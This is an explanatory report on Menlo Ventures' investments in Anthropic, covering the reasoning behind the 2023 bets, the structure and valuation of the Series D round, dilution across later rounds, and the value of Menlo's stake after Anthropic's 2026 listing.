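# Menlo Ventures' investments in Anthropic

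## Why Menlo invested in Anthropic in 2023

Menlo Ventures is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that holds shares in Anthropic, the artificial intelligence company behind the Claude models. Menlo first invested in May 2023, when Anthropic had no revenue, and at the end of that year it agreed to lead a $750 million funding round. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Menlo's stake was then worth more than $20 billion, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* (2026), a Reuters story.

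H. DuBose Montgomery, a 27-year-old electrical engineer from Bell Labs, started Menlo in 1976, according to Menlo Ventures' *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026). The firm became known for backing companies early, including Uber, Roku and Siri. Before the rise of AI, however, it had struggled to stand out, and its 2015 and 2018 funds had middling returns, the venture capital newsletter Newcomer reported in July 2026. Matt Murphy, the partner behind the Anthropic investment, joined Menlo in 2015 after more than 15 years at Kleiner Perkins, according to his staff profile, Menlo Ventures' *Matt Murphy*. He had sat in on Google's board meetings from Kleiner's first investment until Google went public.

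Anthropic is much younger. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, among them Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, puts their departure down to tension over ethics and safety. Safety is also the company's stated purpose. In its statement of core views, Anthropic called AI safety research "urgently important" and saw enough evidence to prepare seriously for a world that AI transforms. (It is a public benefit corporation too, which means it must by law balance its shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose.)

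### How a venture firm buys into a company

A venture firm raises most of the money for a fund from limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, and tells them beforehand what sort of company the fund will back. An early-stage fund invests at low prices in companies that may have little more than a team and an idea, while a growth fund invests later, at higher prices, and expects a company to have sales. Most startups return little or nothing, so a fund depends on the few investments that multiply many times over. Murphy says the usual aim is at least ten times the money invested.

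Startups sell new shares in rounds called Series A, Series B and so on. One investor, the lead, negotiates the price and terms and usually invests or brings in the most money. Others then join on those terms. The share price implies a valuation for the whole company, either before the new money goes in (pre-money) or after (post-money).

The Series C that Menlo joined in 2023 raised $450 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion, according to VCCircle. If that is the post-money figure, the round's investors together bought a tenth of Anthropic. A valuation of $4.1 billion has also circulated, and it may be the pre-money figure, since it is lower by roughly the size of the round. Murphy has put the valuation at more than $4 billion.

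### A deal that fit neither fund

Murphy gave his fullest account of the decision on a podcast, The Peel, on October 26, 2026. Huxiu's *Anthropic早期投资人马特·墨菲复盘零收入阶段投资，称多数大模型实验室难有好结局* (2026) contains much of it in excerpts translated into Chinese. The account is an investor's recollection from just before a listing, and the host had also invested in Anthropic, so neither speaker had much reason to criticize the investment.

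By this account, Menlo had the chance to lead the Series C and passed it up because Anthropic didn't fit easily into either of its funds. The price was too high for the early-stage fund, since even doubling the investment would barely change the fund's overall return. For the growth fund, Anthropic was too early. Menlo considered early growth to mean $3 million to $10 million in yearly revenue, and Anthropic had neither revenue nor a launched product. Even Google, which had no way of making money when Kleiner invested, already had heavy use, while Anthropic had no users.

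The doubts inside the firm were the usual venture capital ones about the size of the return. If Anthropic's valuation rose from $4 billion to $9 billion, that would do little for a fund. A tenfold return required a company worth $40 billion or $45 billion, which Murphy recalls sounded crazy when selling a startup for $4 billion would have ranked among the great venture successes. He worried that his partners would think he had lost his mind, but says they were supportive. AllMind's *From 'heartburn' to $14 billion*, a digest of a press report from before the listing, also describes the investment as off-strategy and says Menlo declined to lead the round. Anthropic passed the $45 billion mark in less than two years, raising money at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025.

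Menlo bent its rules and invested without leading the round, aiming to lead the next one. Murphy credits that first investment with everything that followed. As a shareholder, Menlo helped Anthropic hire people and meet customers, and he doubts that Anthropic would otherwise have trusted Menlo with the later deal.

Menlo pursued Anthropic without changing its broader strategy. On November 16, 2023, it announced $1.35 billion in new funds, and Murphy told Bloomberg that they would make no later-stage investments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Menlo Ventures Raises $1.35 Billion in Funds for AI Investments* (2023). PYMNTS's *Menlo Ventures Raises $1.35 Billion for Fledgling AI Firms* quotes him as adding that the worst valuations had been "in the growth market where we don't play". Yet he later said that he had decided in September or October to pursue Anthropic's next round, at about four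 times the price of the last one. These statements can be reconciled because most of the money for that round came from outside Menlo's regular funds, but they show how unusual Anthropic was for the firm.

In March 2025 Menlo described its first investment as "pre-revenue and pre-launch in May 2023", but Murphy dates the launch of Anthropic's product to April 2023. Most likely, Menlo decided to invest before the launch and the round closed after it.

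Menlo led Anthropic's Series D. Anthropic had already sold shares in a Series A, B and C, so the title of 20VC's July 2026 podcast episode with Murphy, *Leading Anthropic's First Ever Round*, is wrong. Spark Capital led the Series C, and VCCircle identifies Spark as the first venture firm to lead any Anthropic round. Raising money had not always been easy for Anthropic. A podcast listing on PodRocket advertises an interview with the investor Anj Midha about the company's "brutal early days" and the 21 venture firms that turned it down.

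### The reasons Menlo gives

On The Peel, Murphy recalled his partners agreeing that Anthropic was at least the second-best company in its field, with the strongest technical team and models that scored very well on tests, and that the market would be enormous. He described the team as the people who made ChatGPT, which is imprecise. Anthropic's founders had worked on earlier GPT models but left OpenAI well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

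In its anniversary post of June 2026, Menlo Ventures wrote that ChatGPT was a household name by 2023 and many people thought the race was over, but the firm was convinced that the market could hold "another independent foundation model company" (a foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products). Murphy made the same case on TechCrunch's Equity podcast on July 23, 2026. According to Recall's *Menlo Ventures’ Matt Murphy on why Anthropic is winning* (2026), Menlo saw Anthropic as the best candidate for a strong number two and thought of market leadership as a prospect ten years away. Recall's text needs some care because it was written by software, does not mark who is speaking, and gets at least one number wrong, giving the $4 billion valuation as the sum Anthropic was trying to raise.

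Menlo also invested in Anthropic to strengthen its wider AI investing. Murphy argued on The Peel that a firm that wanted to lead in AI investing had to own a piece of one of the top two model companies. The anniversary post similarly says that Anthropic "could anchor our broader AI strategy". In November 2023, *Menlo Raises $1.35 Billion to Fund a New Generation of Startups* (2023) was already citing the firm's backing of Amodei as a reason for founders to take its money. This helps explain why the partners would accept a deal that suited neither fund. They expected part of the return to come from other deals that the Anthropic name would bring in. In July 2024 Menlo and Anthropic set up the Anthology Fund, a joint $100 million program for young startups, which had backed more than 60 companies by June 2026.

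Business demand is harder to tie to a particular investment decision. According to Recall's summary, Anthropic's "clear focus on the enterprise market" drove the decision, and the pillars of the thesis were the team, its technical advantage and its big strategic partners. But Murphy said on The Peel that Amodei and his colleagues had not at first expected to build a company around business customers, and that the alliances with Amazon and Google led them to do so. Amazon first invested in the third quarter of 2023, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which draws on Amazon's filings. So the focus on business and the Amazon partnership are good reasons for the round Menlo led that winter, but they can hardly have mattered much in May. Murphy tends to run the two decisions together in interviews.

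Hindsight makes Menlo's explanation hard to assess, because nearly everything it has published on why it invested dates from 2025 and 2026, when the bet had clearly paid off. The post closest to the investment, from November 2023, includes Anthropic in a list of five AI companies, between Abnormal and Cleanlab. Other experienced investors turned Anthropic down. Sequoia Capital passed at lower prices and first invested only in 2026, in a round that valued the company at $380 billion. Menlo's partners judged better than these investors, but it is unclear how much of the reasoning they now give was in their minds at the time.

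### Where safety comes in

Menlo argues that Anthropic's safety work matters because business customers will pay for a model they can trust. It says little or nothing about two other reasons an investor might care about safety. An investor might think that advanced AI is dangerous and want careful people to build it, or it might expect the mission to attract researchers who would otherwise work elsewhere.

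The posts of November 2023 and June 2026 do not give safety as a reason for investing in Anthropic. The anniversary post praises the founders' "clarity of purpose" as a mark of "a category leader", which refers to winning markets rather than to safety. *Powering AI Innovation*, Menlo Ventures' application page for the Anthology Fund, promoted Claude to founders in 2024 as the best-performing language model in the world. When the fund launched, Anthropic did list "trust and safety tooling" among the five areas it would back, alongside consumer products and infrastructure, but this was a kind of startup to invest in rather than a reason for owning Anthropic.

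Menlo Ventures' *Tripling Down on Anthropic* (2025), published in March, gives safety a proper mention. It cites Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to judge and correct its own answers against a written set of principles. Menlo argues that models built this way are reliable and steerable, so that "businesses can trust and integrate AI seamlessly into their workflows". That is useful to a bank that wants its chatbot to stay on script, but it is much narrower than what Anthropic's founders said they were worried about.

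Salesforce Ventures, the investment arm of the software company Salesforce, also invested in the Series C. When it announced the investment, it said that the two companies shared a vision of technology "rooted in safety". *Behind the Investment*, which it published later, describes how it tried out Constitutional AI with technology chiefs at large companies and with Salesforce's own product teams, and concluded that the method was "a key selling point". Salesforce Ventures was still treating safety as a product feature, but it described a check it ran before investing, and Menlo's published case describes no such check.

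By July 2026, Menlo was making a stronger claim about safety. Recall's summary of the Equity interview describes trust and safety as "a core part" of the investment thesis and something that set Anthropic apart with business customers, although safety is missing from the summary's list of pillars. Menlo also comes closest to a moral argument in this interview, describing Anthropic's leaders as mission-driven, thoughtful about their technology's effects on society, and investing in the life sciences for the good it could do as well as for revenue. Menlo is praising the founders' motives here, which leaves open whether it shares them.

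When the interviewer on The Peel asked why the world's best researchers follow Amodei, Murphy answered that they like to work for someone like themselves. He described Amodei as a technologist to the core and Sam Altman of OpenAI as more of a businessman. He added that researchers want to join Amodei's vision, which he did not describe, and that Anthropic has a good culture with little drama.

### Menlo's surveys of the market

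Menlo also publishes research relevant to its own investment in Anthropic, including *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* and a *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Journalists and analysts often use such figures to judge which companies are winning business customers. For the December 2025 edition, Menlo surveyed 495 US AI decision-makers at large organizations. It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023, and 54% of spending on models for coding. If the figures are right, they strongly support Menlo's 2023 bet on a second company.

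Menlo profits when people believe its survey numbers. AllMind, a financial analysis service, reported them in September 2026 with the warning that this was "a survey by an interested party", and expected the audited disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus to supersede them. Menlo advertises its holding throughout its website, which gives readers reason to be careful but doesn't show whether the numbers are too high.

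The survey estimates shares of spending, and a handful of very large customers can account for much of the money. An estimate built on 495 answers therefore depends heavily on which big spenders happen to be among the respondents and on how well they know their own bills. The usual margin of error for a poll of that size (four or five percentage points) applies to shares of respondents, so it would understate the uncertainty.

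Evidence from outside Menlo suggests that Anthropic was very probably taking a larger share of business spending, whether or not the share was 40% in late 2025. Anthropic put its annualized revenue at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and about $9 billion at the end, and VCCircle put it at about $81 billion in October 2026. The OpenRouter data cited in the Equity interview is weaker evidence of Anthropic's lead than it looks, because Menlo also owns a stake in OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models.

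### When safety costs money

In 2026, safety and profit conflicted for a while, although Menlo's account presents them as aligned. In February, Anthropic publicly refused to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use its models for two purposes. In March, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which put its federal business in doubt. AllMind reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had retaliated unlawfully, while a dispute over a separate designation continued in another court. In June, the government also used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two strongest models, and the company switched both models off for all customers for 18 days.

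Menlo published its anniversary post on June 23, during that shutdown and while the Pentagon case was unresolved. The post mentions neither. The omission doesn't mean much, since a firm announcing $3 billion in new money has little reason to discuss its best investment's disputes with the US government.

The Equity interview a month later came closer to the subject. Recall's summary says Anthropic benefits from its dealings with the Trump administration, but it gives no reason and doesn't identify the speaker. The summary also criticizes the government's case-by-case handling of new models as unpredictable and favors a settled framework in which industry experts, rather than officials, do the judging. It defends Anthropic's slow release of powerful models, arguing that a catastrophe or security breach could damage the industry's reputation and hold back later innovation.

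An investor can make this argument for caution without giving anything up, because it treats caution as a way to protect future growth. The argument does not obviously apply if caution would cause lasting losses. That could happen under Anthropic's safety policy, which allows the company to pause work on its models, a clause that AllMind lists among the risks for shareholders. A delayed release postpones revenue by weeks or months, but a pause in development could let a competitor take the market. Menlo's bet on one of the top two companies would then conflict with Anthropic's stated purpose.

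## How the $750 million round was put together

Menlo turned down the chance to lead Anthropic's Series C in May 2023, but by December it was leading the Series D. On December 20, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was in talks to raise $750 million in a round that Menlo would lead. Within hours, Reuters published *Anthropic seeking to raise $750 million in funding round* and Bloomberg Law published *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $750 Million, Led by Menlo Ventures* (2023).

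In the first week of January 2024, Menlo disclosed in a regulatory filing that it planned to raise $500 million through a vehicle named Menlo Inflection AI Partners. Despite its name, the vehicle was for buying shares in Anthropic, not in Inflection AI, a competing model company. On January 5, Albergotti (2024) wrote in *Why hot AI startup Anthropic wanted a lower valuation*, a story for the news site Semafor, that he expected the round to close within days. Anthropic had hoped to raise the money quietly over the holidays, he wrote, but the leak drew more interest. The round was still open on January 11, when the business magazine Forbes published a fuller account. Menlo closed the deal in February, according to OODA Loop's *Inside the Funding Frenzy at Anthropic, One of A.I.’s Hottest Start-Ups*, an extract from a New York Times story of that month.

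### Why Anthropic accepted

Anthropic had not planned to raise money that winter. Four people told Forbes that the company had told investors it preferred to wait until the second half of 2024. By then it would have had more revenue to show, and the round would probably have been larger. Menlo, still a small shareholder, wanted to increase its stake before then, so it made an unsolicited offer.

The offer suited Anthropic largely because it took little effort. Amodei is not known to enjoy fundraising, and one of the company's technical leaders told investors that leaving it to Menlo had given them more time to code. A source told Forbes that Anthropic's attitude was to take a deal at "a threshold that's interesting" and work out the rest later.

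Anthropic also had a use for the cash, as it wanted to increase its headcount by about 20%, according to a summary of the Forbes article on Best of AI, a news digest. Amazon had already promised up to $4 billion and Google $2 billion, but much of that money was due later, and Anthropic had agreed to spend some of what it raised on its investors' chips and cloud services. Menlo sells no computing, so its money came without that condition. The round also settled terms for the Amazon and Google investments.

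Two people told Albergotti that Menlo had also been a major source of new customers for Anthropic's models, which was part of why Anthropic agreed to the structure Menlo proposed. Murphy says much the same today, but the two people spoke in January 2024, before anyone knew how the investment would turn out. Their account makes the claim about customers one of the better-supported parts of Menlo's story, though they may have had ties to the firm.

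The deal surprised some existing shareholders. "We complained to the company," one of them told Forbes, in an extract on OODA Loop, adding that Anthropic had apologized and said it had no time. They had reason to complain, because Anthropic had asked investors to wait, and those who did then saw a small shareholder negotiate the price of the next round. Competitive bidding might have raised that price and diluted existing shareholders less.

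Investors' complaints about missing the deal suggest that there was demand for it, although some people in Silicon Valley wondered whether Anthropic was having trouble raising money.

### Where the money came from

Menlo could hardly have paid for the whole round out of its regular funds. It had announced $1.35 billion in new funds a month earlier, and the round would have taken more than half of that. Venture funds usually limit how much they invest in a single startup, because their limited partners expect their money to be spread across many companies.

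A special purpose vehicle, or SPV, gets around the limit. The venture firm sets up a legal entity whose only job is to own shares in one company. It then offers investors, often its own limited partners, the chance to put in money on top of what they have committed to its funds. The entity pools their money and buys the shares, so the company deals with one shareholder instead of dozens, and the venture firm manages the holding. When the firm eventually sells the shares, it passes on the proceeds after deducting its fees and its carried interest, which is a cut of the profit. At the customary rate of 20%, an investor whose $10 million grew to $30 million would give up $4 million in carried interest. (Menlo's rate for this vehicle may have been different.)

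The SPV gave Menlo a much bigger stake than its funds could afford, and a share of the gains on other people's money. The limited partners could invest in a company they had chosen, but they carried most of the loss if the price proved too high. Albergotti notes that startups would normally rather have investors buy shares directly, as the cleanest option. Anthropic tolerated the SPV in this round but later banned such arrangements.

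The vehicle was supposed to supply $500 million of the $750 million. A source confirmed to Forbes that the other $250 million would come from Menlo's own funds and "contributions from insiders". In venture capital, "insiders" usually means a company's existing shareholders, and Forbes also expected the round to include shares for investors with pro rata rights. These rights let an investor buy enough new shares to keep its percentage of the company, so a holder of 2% could buy 2% of this round, or $15 million. One source said Spark Capital, which had led the Series C, was one of these investors. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for private companies' shares, lists Spark among the Series D investors.

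Two sources said other shares were for Anthropic's employees, although it is unclear whether these came out of the $750 million. Either way, Menlo and its vehicle probably bought somewhat less than the $750 million that headlines attributed to them.

A Reuters story published by VCCircle in November 2026 says Menlo raised all $750 million through the vehicle, from limited partners. Reuters, looking back almost three years later, probably mistook the size of the round for the size of the vehicle, since a $750 million vehicle would have left no room in the round for Menlo's own funds or for Spark. Menlo may still have raised more than the $500 million it first planned, because a filing made before a deal closes gives only a target.

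### What the round valued Anthropic at

Reporters agreed on the size of the round but not on the valuation. Two people told The Information that the valuation was $15 billion before the investment, while a third said the final price could top $18 billion. Bloomberg Law reported "as much as $18.4 billion" without saying whether that included the new money. A single source told Reuters that $18.4 billion was the valuation before the round, but Forbes wrote that the round would raise the valuation to that figure. In February the New York Times reported $15 billion, according to the Ben's Bites newsletter item *How Anthropic raised $7.3B over the past year*.

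The differences affect how much of Anthropic the round's investors bought between them:

| Valuation | Reported by | Share that $750 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion pre-money | The Information | 4.8% |
| $18.4 billion pre-money | Reuters | 3.9% |
| $18.4 billion post-money | Forbes, Forge | 4.1% |

These percentages assume that the round included no other new shares. The $18.4 billion valuation was most likely post-money. Forge, which bases its valuations on the certificates of incorporation that companies file, lists it as post-money, at $30 a share. Reuters' source probably mislabeled the figure.

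The valuation rose about fourfold from the Series C, but the share price rose only about 2.7 times, from $11.23 to $30, according to Forge. The rest of the increase came from a larger number of shares, so the common description of the round as a near-quadrupling is a little misleading.

Adding Menlo's $750 million to the $15 billion gives only $15.75 billion, so if both figures are right, something else must account for the other $2.65 billion. The obvious candidates are Amazon and Google. Amazon had put in $1.25 billion through a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares. When such a note converts, the company issues shares to the lender in place of the debt, usually at the price of the latest round or at a discount to it. The conversion brings in no new cash, but a post-money valuation includes the new shares. According to Best of AI, Amazon's note and $500 million from Google were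 both to convert in the Menlo round, while a further $2.75 billion from Amazon and $1.5 billion from Google were to come later.

The following sum is an inference from those figures, and nobody reported it at the time. Adding $750 million from the round, $1.25 billion from Amazon and $500 million from Google to $15 billion gives $17.5 billion. The three additions account for about three-quarters of the gap, leaving $900 million unexplained.

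A discount for Amazon could explain much of the remainder. From the Series E onward, Forge lists some Anthropic shares at $20.93, far below what other investors paid in the same rounds. These shares total about $4.25 billion, which is close to Amazon's original $4 billion plus interest. If the first $1.25 billion converted at $20.93, Amazon would get about 60 million shares, worth $1.8 billion at the Series D price of $30. That would bring the total to roughly $18 billion, and employee shares could account for the rest.

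There is a problem with this explanation, which is that Amazon's note almost certainly did not convert in the Menlo round. The whole Series D comes to about $1.32 billion in Forge's list. The $750 million round and Google's $500 million nearly fill it, so Amazon's $1.25 billion can't fit. (Forge is not reliable on everything. It omits Menlo from its Series D investors and dates the largest block of shares to October 2023. But even if the names and dates are wrong, the total is too small.)

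Amazon's accounts also support this. Amazon kept any rise in the notes' value out of its reported profit until they converted to stock, then moved the gain into profit. Its annual report for 2025 (Amazon, 2026) shows a gain of $5.6 billion on the line for these transfers, mostly from Anthropic notes that became nonvoting preferred stock, compared with a loss of $7 million for 2024. GeekWire's *Amazon deepens Anthropic ties with equity conversion adding billions to Q1 profit* dates a partial conversion to the first quarter of 2025, around the time of Anthropic's next big round.

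The two valuations would be consistent if the $18.4 billion included shares that Anthropic had promised to Amazon but not yet issued. Private valuations are often fully diluted, meaning they count such shares, and Forbes described the round as formalizing Amazon's and Google's terms rather than completing their investments. In that case, $15 billion was the value before any of the new money, and $18.4 billion was the value after all of it, including Amazon's first note. This seems the best explanation, but it depends on terms that none of these reports gives in full.

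Anthropic may also have wanted a lower valuation than it could have gotten. Albergotti reported that earlier investors were entitled to more shares if the valuation reached certain thresholds, which gave the company a reason to stay below them. For example, if a backer were owed another 1% of Anthropic at a $20 billion valuation, pricing the round at $21 billion instead of $19 billion would leave existing shareholders worse off. The higher valuation would reduce the dilution from a $750 million investment by about 0.4 percentage points, but it would trigger the extra 1%.

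The account is plausible, but it relies on unnamed sources, and Albergotti does not say what the thresholds were or who held the rights. He also says the terms were only part of the reason. Another part may be that Anthropic took a quick offer from one investor instead of holding an auction.

### The objection to the price

Some observers thought the price was far too high, even at the lower valuation. In a column published soon after the news broke, Amir Efrati of The Information calculated that $15 billion was at least 75 times Anthropic's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve). That multiple was many times what stock market investors paid for public companies, and higher than what investors were then paying for OpenAI. Efrati could understand why Google or Nvidia would buy shares at inflated prices, but not why venture capitalists known for backing young startups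 would.

The true multiple was probably higher than 75. A $15 billion valuation at 75 times revenue implies revenue of about $200 million a year, but the New York Times reported in February that Anthropic's monthly revenue had reached about $8 million, or $96 million a year. At that rate, the price was about 156 times revenue at a $15 billion valuation and about 192 times at $18.4 billion. The $200 million may have been partly a forecast. According to Best of AI's summary of Forbes, Anthropic's sales projections had risen rapidly in recent months, but much of the revenue had yet to materialize.

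The argument for paying this price was that revenue would grow. A multiple of 192 falls to about 19 if revenue grows tenfold, and people close to Anthropic were telling Albergotti that its revenue had started to climb steeply. By the start of 2025, annualized revenue was about $1 billion, so the $18.4 billion price from a year earlier was about 18 times the new figure.

In January 2024 that outcome was far from obvious. Anthropic had only recently begun to build a sales team and had little consumer following, while ChatGPT was becoming the dominant brand. Albergotti thought it was unclear where the company fit. Many business customers found the most advanced models too slow or too expensive and were looking for smaller ones, such as Meta's Llama models. Albergotti compared arguing over which AI companies would win to debating whether web search would be won by Ask Jeeves or Lycos, two search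 engines that both lost.

Menlo did have some protection if growth disappointed. The Series D shares were preferred stock with a one-times liquidation preference, according to Forge, so if the company were sold, their holders could take back what they had paid before ordinary shareholders received anything. By Forge's figures, Anthropic had sold about $2.9 billion of preferred stock by the end of the Series D. Adding everything Amazon and Google had yet to convert or invest brings the total to about $8.4 billion. A sale at half the round's valuation would have repaid all these investors. The preference would have been worth little if Anthropic had lost to OpenAI so badly that nobody wanted to buy it.

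## What the stake cost and what it is worth

*Menlo Ventures Sees IRR of 40%+ on Recent Funds* (Renbarger, 2026) reports that Menlo has invested about $1 billion in Anthropic, ten times as much as in its second-largest holding. If Menlo has sold none of its shares, they were worth roughly $30 billion to $36 billion on December 4, 2026. The range is wide because reports give different figures for how many shares Menlo owns.

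### Menlo's part in each round

| Round | Date | Valuation | Lead investors | Menlo's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series C | May 2023 | $4.5 billion | Spark Capital | Invested, amount undisclosed |
| Series D | February 2024 | $18.4 billion | Menlo Ventures | Led, with more than $500 million |
| Series E | March 2025 | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | Invested, amount undisclosed |
| Series F | September 2025 | $183 billion | Iconiq, Fidelity, Lightspeed | Invested by its own account, amount undisclosed |
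| Series G | February 2026 | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue | Invested by its own account, amount undisclosed |
| Series H | May 2026 | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | Invested by its own account, amount undisclosed |
| Public offering | November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | None (sold through banks) | Existing shareholder |

The private valuations are most likely all post-money, and the last figure is fully diluted at the offer price of $83 a share.

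The $500 million or more that went into the Series D came from Menlo's SPV and its main funds together, Renbarger reported. That leaves roughly $500 million or less for the Series C and the four rounds after the D. (Renbarger dates the Series D to July 2024, but that was when Menlo and Anthropic launched their joint startup fund. The round had closed in February.)

In June 2026 Menlo Ventures wrote that it had invested in every round since the Series D. Outside confirmation of its investments is patchy. Anthropic's Series C announcement does not mention Menlo, but *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023), a notice from Spark's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, does. For the Series F, Anthropic named three lead investors and 19 other "significant investors", but not Menlo. This omission doesn't contradict Menlo's claim, because a firm with about $500 million to spread over five rounds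 can't have supplied much of the $13 billion raised.

Anthropic had also made it harder for Menlo to invest money from outside its funds when it began to restrict SPVs in the summer of 2025, ahead of the Series F. Menlo had used an SPV in 2024 to invest more than its funds could afford, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls a "workaround". Menlo would then have had to pay for later rounds out of its regular funds, which is consistent with its known holdings. Renbarger reports a single Anthropic SPV, from 2024, and finds the other shares in two early-stage funds and two growth funds.

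The restriction may be one reason Menlo bought little in the later rounds, but the prices alone could explain it. An investor with 2% of Anthropic would have needed $1.3 billion to buy its proportional share of the $65 billion Series H. Menlo raised $1.35 billion in total in 2023.

### How large the stake is

In June 2026 people familiar with the matter valued Menlo's stake in Anthropic at about $14 billion, according to The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet* (2026). In November a person familiar with the investment told Reuters that Menlo had paid over $1 billion for nearly 1.5% of the company, a stake VCCircle valued at over $20 billion. CNBC valued the stake at about $25 billion at the IPO offer price, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026).

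CNBC's figure of $25 billion works out to about 301 million shares at $83 each. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day of trading. At that price, VCCircle put the company's market value at about $1.3 trillion counting only issued shares and $1.8 trillion fully diluted. Dividing each value by the price gives 13.4 billion issued shares and 18.5 billion fully diluted, so Menlo's stake is about 2.2% of the issued stock, or 1.6% fully diluted.

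CNBC's 1.6% may be further from Reuters' "nearly 1.5%" than it looks, because Reuters' source may have been giving the percentage from before the offering. The June value of $14 billion was 1.45% of the $965 billion at which Anthropic had just raised money. Anthropic then sold new shares to the public and to a group of technology companies, which would have cut 1.45% to about 1.34%. At the offer price, 1.34% is worth $20.6 billion, which fits "over $20 billion" well. If so, Menlo has about a fifth more shares by CNBC's figure than by Reuters'.

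Reuters and CNBC also disagree about Lightspeed, another venture firm. Reuters reports that it owns over 2% of Anthropic, well ahead of Menlo, while CNBC values each firm's stake at $25 billion. The reports may differ because the 2% refers to issued shares and Menlo's 1.5% to fully diluted ones. The prospectus is unlikely to settle this, because US rules generally require a company to disclose the holdings of only its directors, its top executives, holders of more than 5% of a class of voting stock, and anyone selling in the offering.

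The share price has affected the stake's value more than these disagreements have. With 301 million shares, Menlo gains or loses about $300 million for every dollar the price moves. The stake was worth $29 billion at the first day's close and $27 billion a day later. By Thanksgiving the stock had fallen below $83, according to *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026), and it then rebounded to a high of $123.20. Another Fortune article from December 4 put the shares about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120. At that price, Menlo's stake is worth $36 billion by CNBC's share count and $30 billion by the lower count, assuming Menlo has neither bought nor sold shares since the listing.

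### How 4% became 1.6%

The Series D investors together bought about 4.1% of Anthropic. Menlo and its vehicle bought most of that, at least 2.7% of the company if they invested more than $500 million. Menlo's total holding, including shares it bought before and after the Series D, has since shrunk to about 1.6%.

Each new round dilutes every shareholder who doesn't buy enough of it to keep their percentage. In the Series E, new investors paid $3.5 billion for shares in a company valued at $61.5 billion, so they received 5.7% of it and each existing holder kept 94.3% of their earlier percentage. The Series F diluted holders by another 7.1%, the Series H by 6.7%, and the public offering, with the sale to technology companies alongside it, by almost 8%. Together, these four would have reduced a 4.1% stake to about 3.1%. The Series G reduced it further, as did shares issued to employees and to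 Amazon and Google, which together own about 28.4% of the company.

Dilution of this kind costs a shareholder nothing if the new investors pay a fair price. Before the Series E money arrived, Anthropic was worth $58 billion, so a 4% stake was worth $2.32 billion. Afterwards the same shares were 3.77% of a company worth $61.5 billion, which is also $2.32 billion. The holder has a smaller part of a company with more cash. (Shares given to employees are different, since the company receives work for them instead of money.)

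Menlo's stake grew in value because Anthropic's valuation rose more than eightyfold while Menlo's percentage fell by three-fifths. In early 2024, Menlo's 4.1% of $18.4 billion was worth about $750 million. At the offer price, its 1.6% of $1.5 trillion was worth about $25 billion.

Comparing share prices understates this gain because Anthropic must have split its stock, replacing each old share with several new ones. Menlo's $750 million bought only 25 million shares at the Series D price of $30, yet it now holds 301 million. The rise from $30 to $83 a share, which is less than threefold, doesn't account for the split.

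Based on a cost of $1 billion, the stake had grown 20 to 25 times in value by the offering. Terrats lists Menlo, Spark Capital, Factorial Funds and Sound Ventures as the only four venture firms whose stakes are worth more than ten times what they invested. CNBC reports that Menlo's and Lightspeed's stakes are each worth $25 billion, but Lightspeed, which led its first round a year after Menlo, invested more than $3 billion.

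### Who gets the gain

Most of the gain belongs to Menlo's investors. Using CNBC's figure of $25 billion and a cost of $1 billion, the profit is $24 billion. If Menlo takes the customary 20% as carried interest, the firm and its partners would receive $4.8 billion and the investors $19.2 billion. Menlo's partners probably have some of their own money in the funds too.

How the profit is divided also depends on which vehicle holds the shares. The SPV holds only Anthropic shares, so its investors get all of the gain except Menlo's cut. A regular fund usually subtracts its losses from its gains before the firm takes its share, so the profit on Anthropic first has to cover the losses on startups that failed. Investors' returns also depend on the price their fund paid. Inflection IV, one of the four funds Renbarger lists, was part of the June 2026 fundraise. It probably bought its Anthropic shares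 at a valuation of $380 billion or more, so its investors will have made a much smaller multiple than those who invested at $18.4 billion.

So far the gain is mostly on paper. After the listing, Murphy told CNBC that Menlo's job was to "get dollars back into foundations and endowments", and said the firm had delivered more than $1 billion in returns to each of more than five investors, as Dina reports. Those returns would total over $6 billion. Menlo is unlikely to have already paid out that much in cash from Anthropic, which had been public for two days. Murphy was more likely counting gains in value, perhaps together with payouts from older investments. At the offer price, an investor who funded about $52 million of the Anthropic purchases would have a gain of $1 billion after carried interest, and a large endowment could easily have had $52 million in Menlo's funds and the SPV.

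Menlo had few chances to sell. Some existing shareholders sold in the offering, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion raised, which left at most $1.9 billion for all the sellers. No sale by Menlo appears in coverage of the listing.

Since then, Menlo's shares have almost certainly been under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after an offering. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the timetable. Employees, along with directors and officers who are not founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. The next releases are up to 303 million shares each on December 15 and January 5, and 353 million each on January 19 and February 2. Another 1.7 billion are released after the annual results, and the rest in stages over the following year.

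If the four dated releases apply evenly to all 15.5 billion locked-up shares, Menlo could sell about 8% of its stake by early February, worth around $3 billion at $120 a share. Instead of selling, it could hand shares to its limited partners, as venture firms often do, and let them decide when to sell. The title of The Information's November newsletter, *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*, suggests that many firms were in no hurry.

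### What the stake did for Menlo

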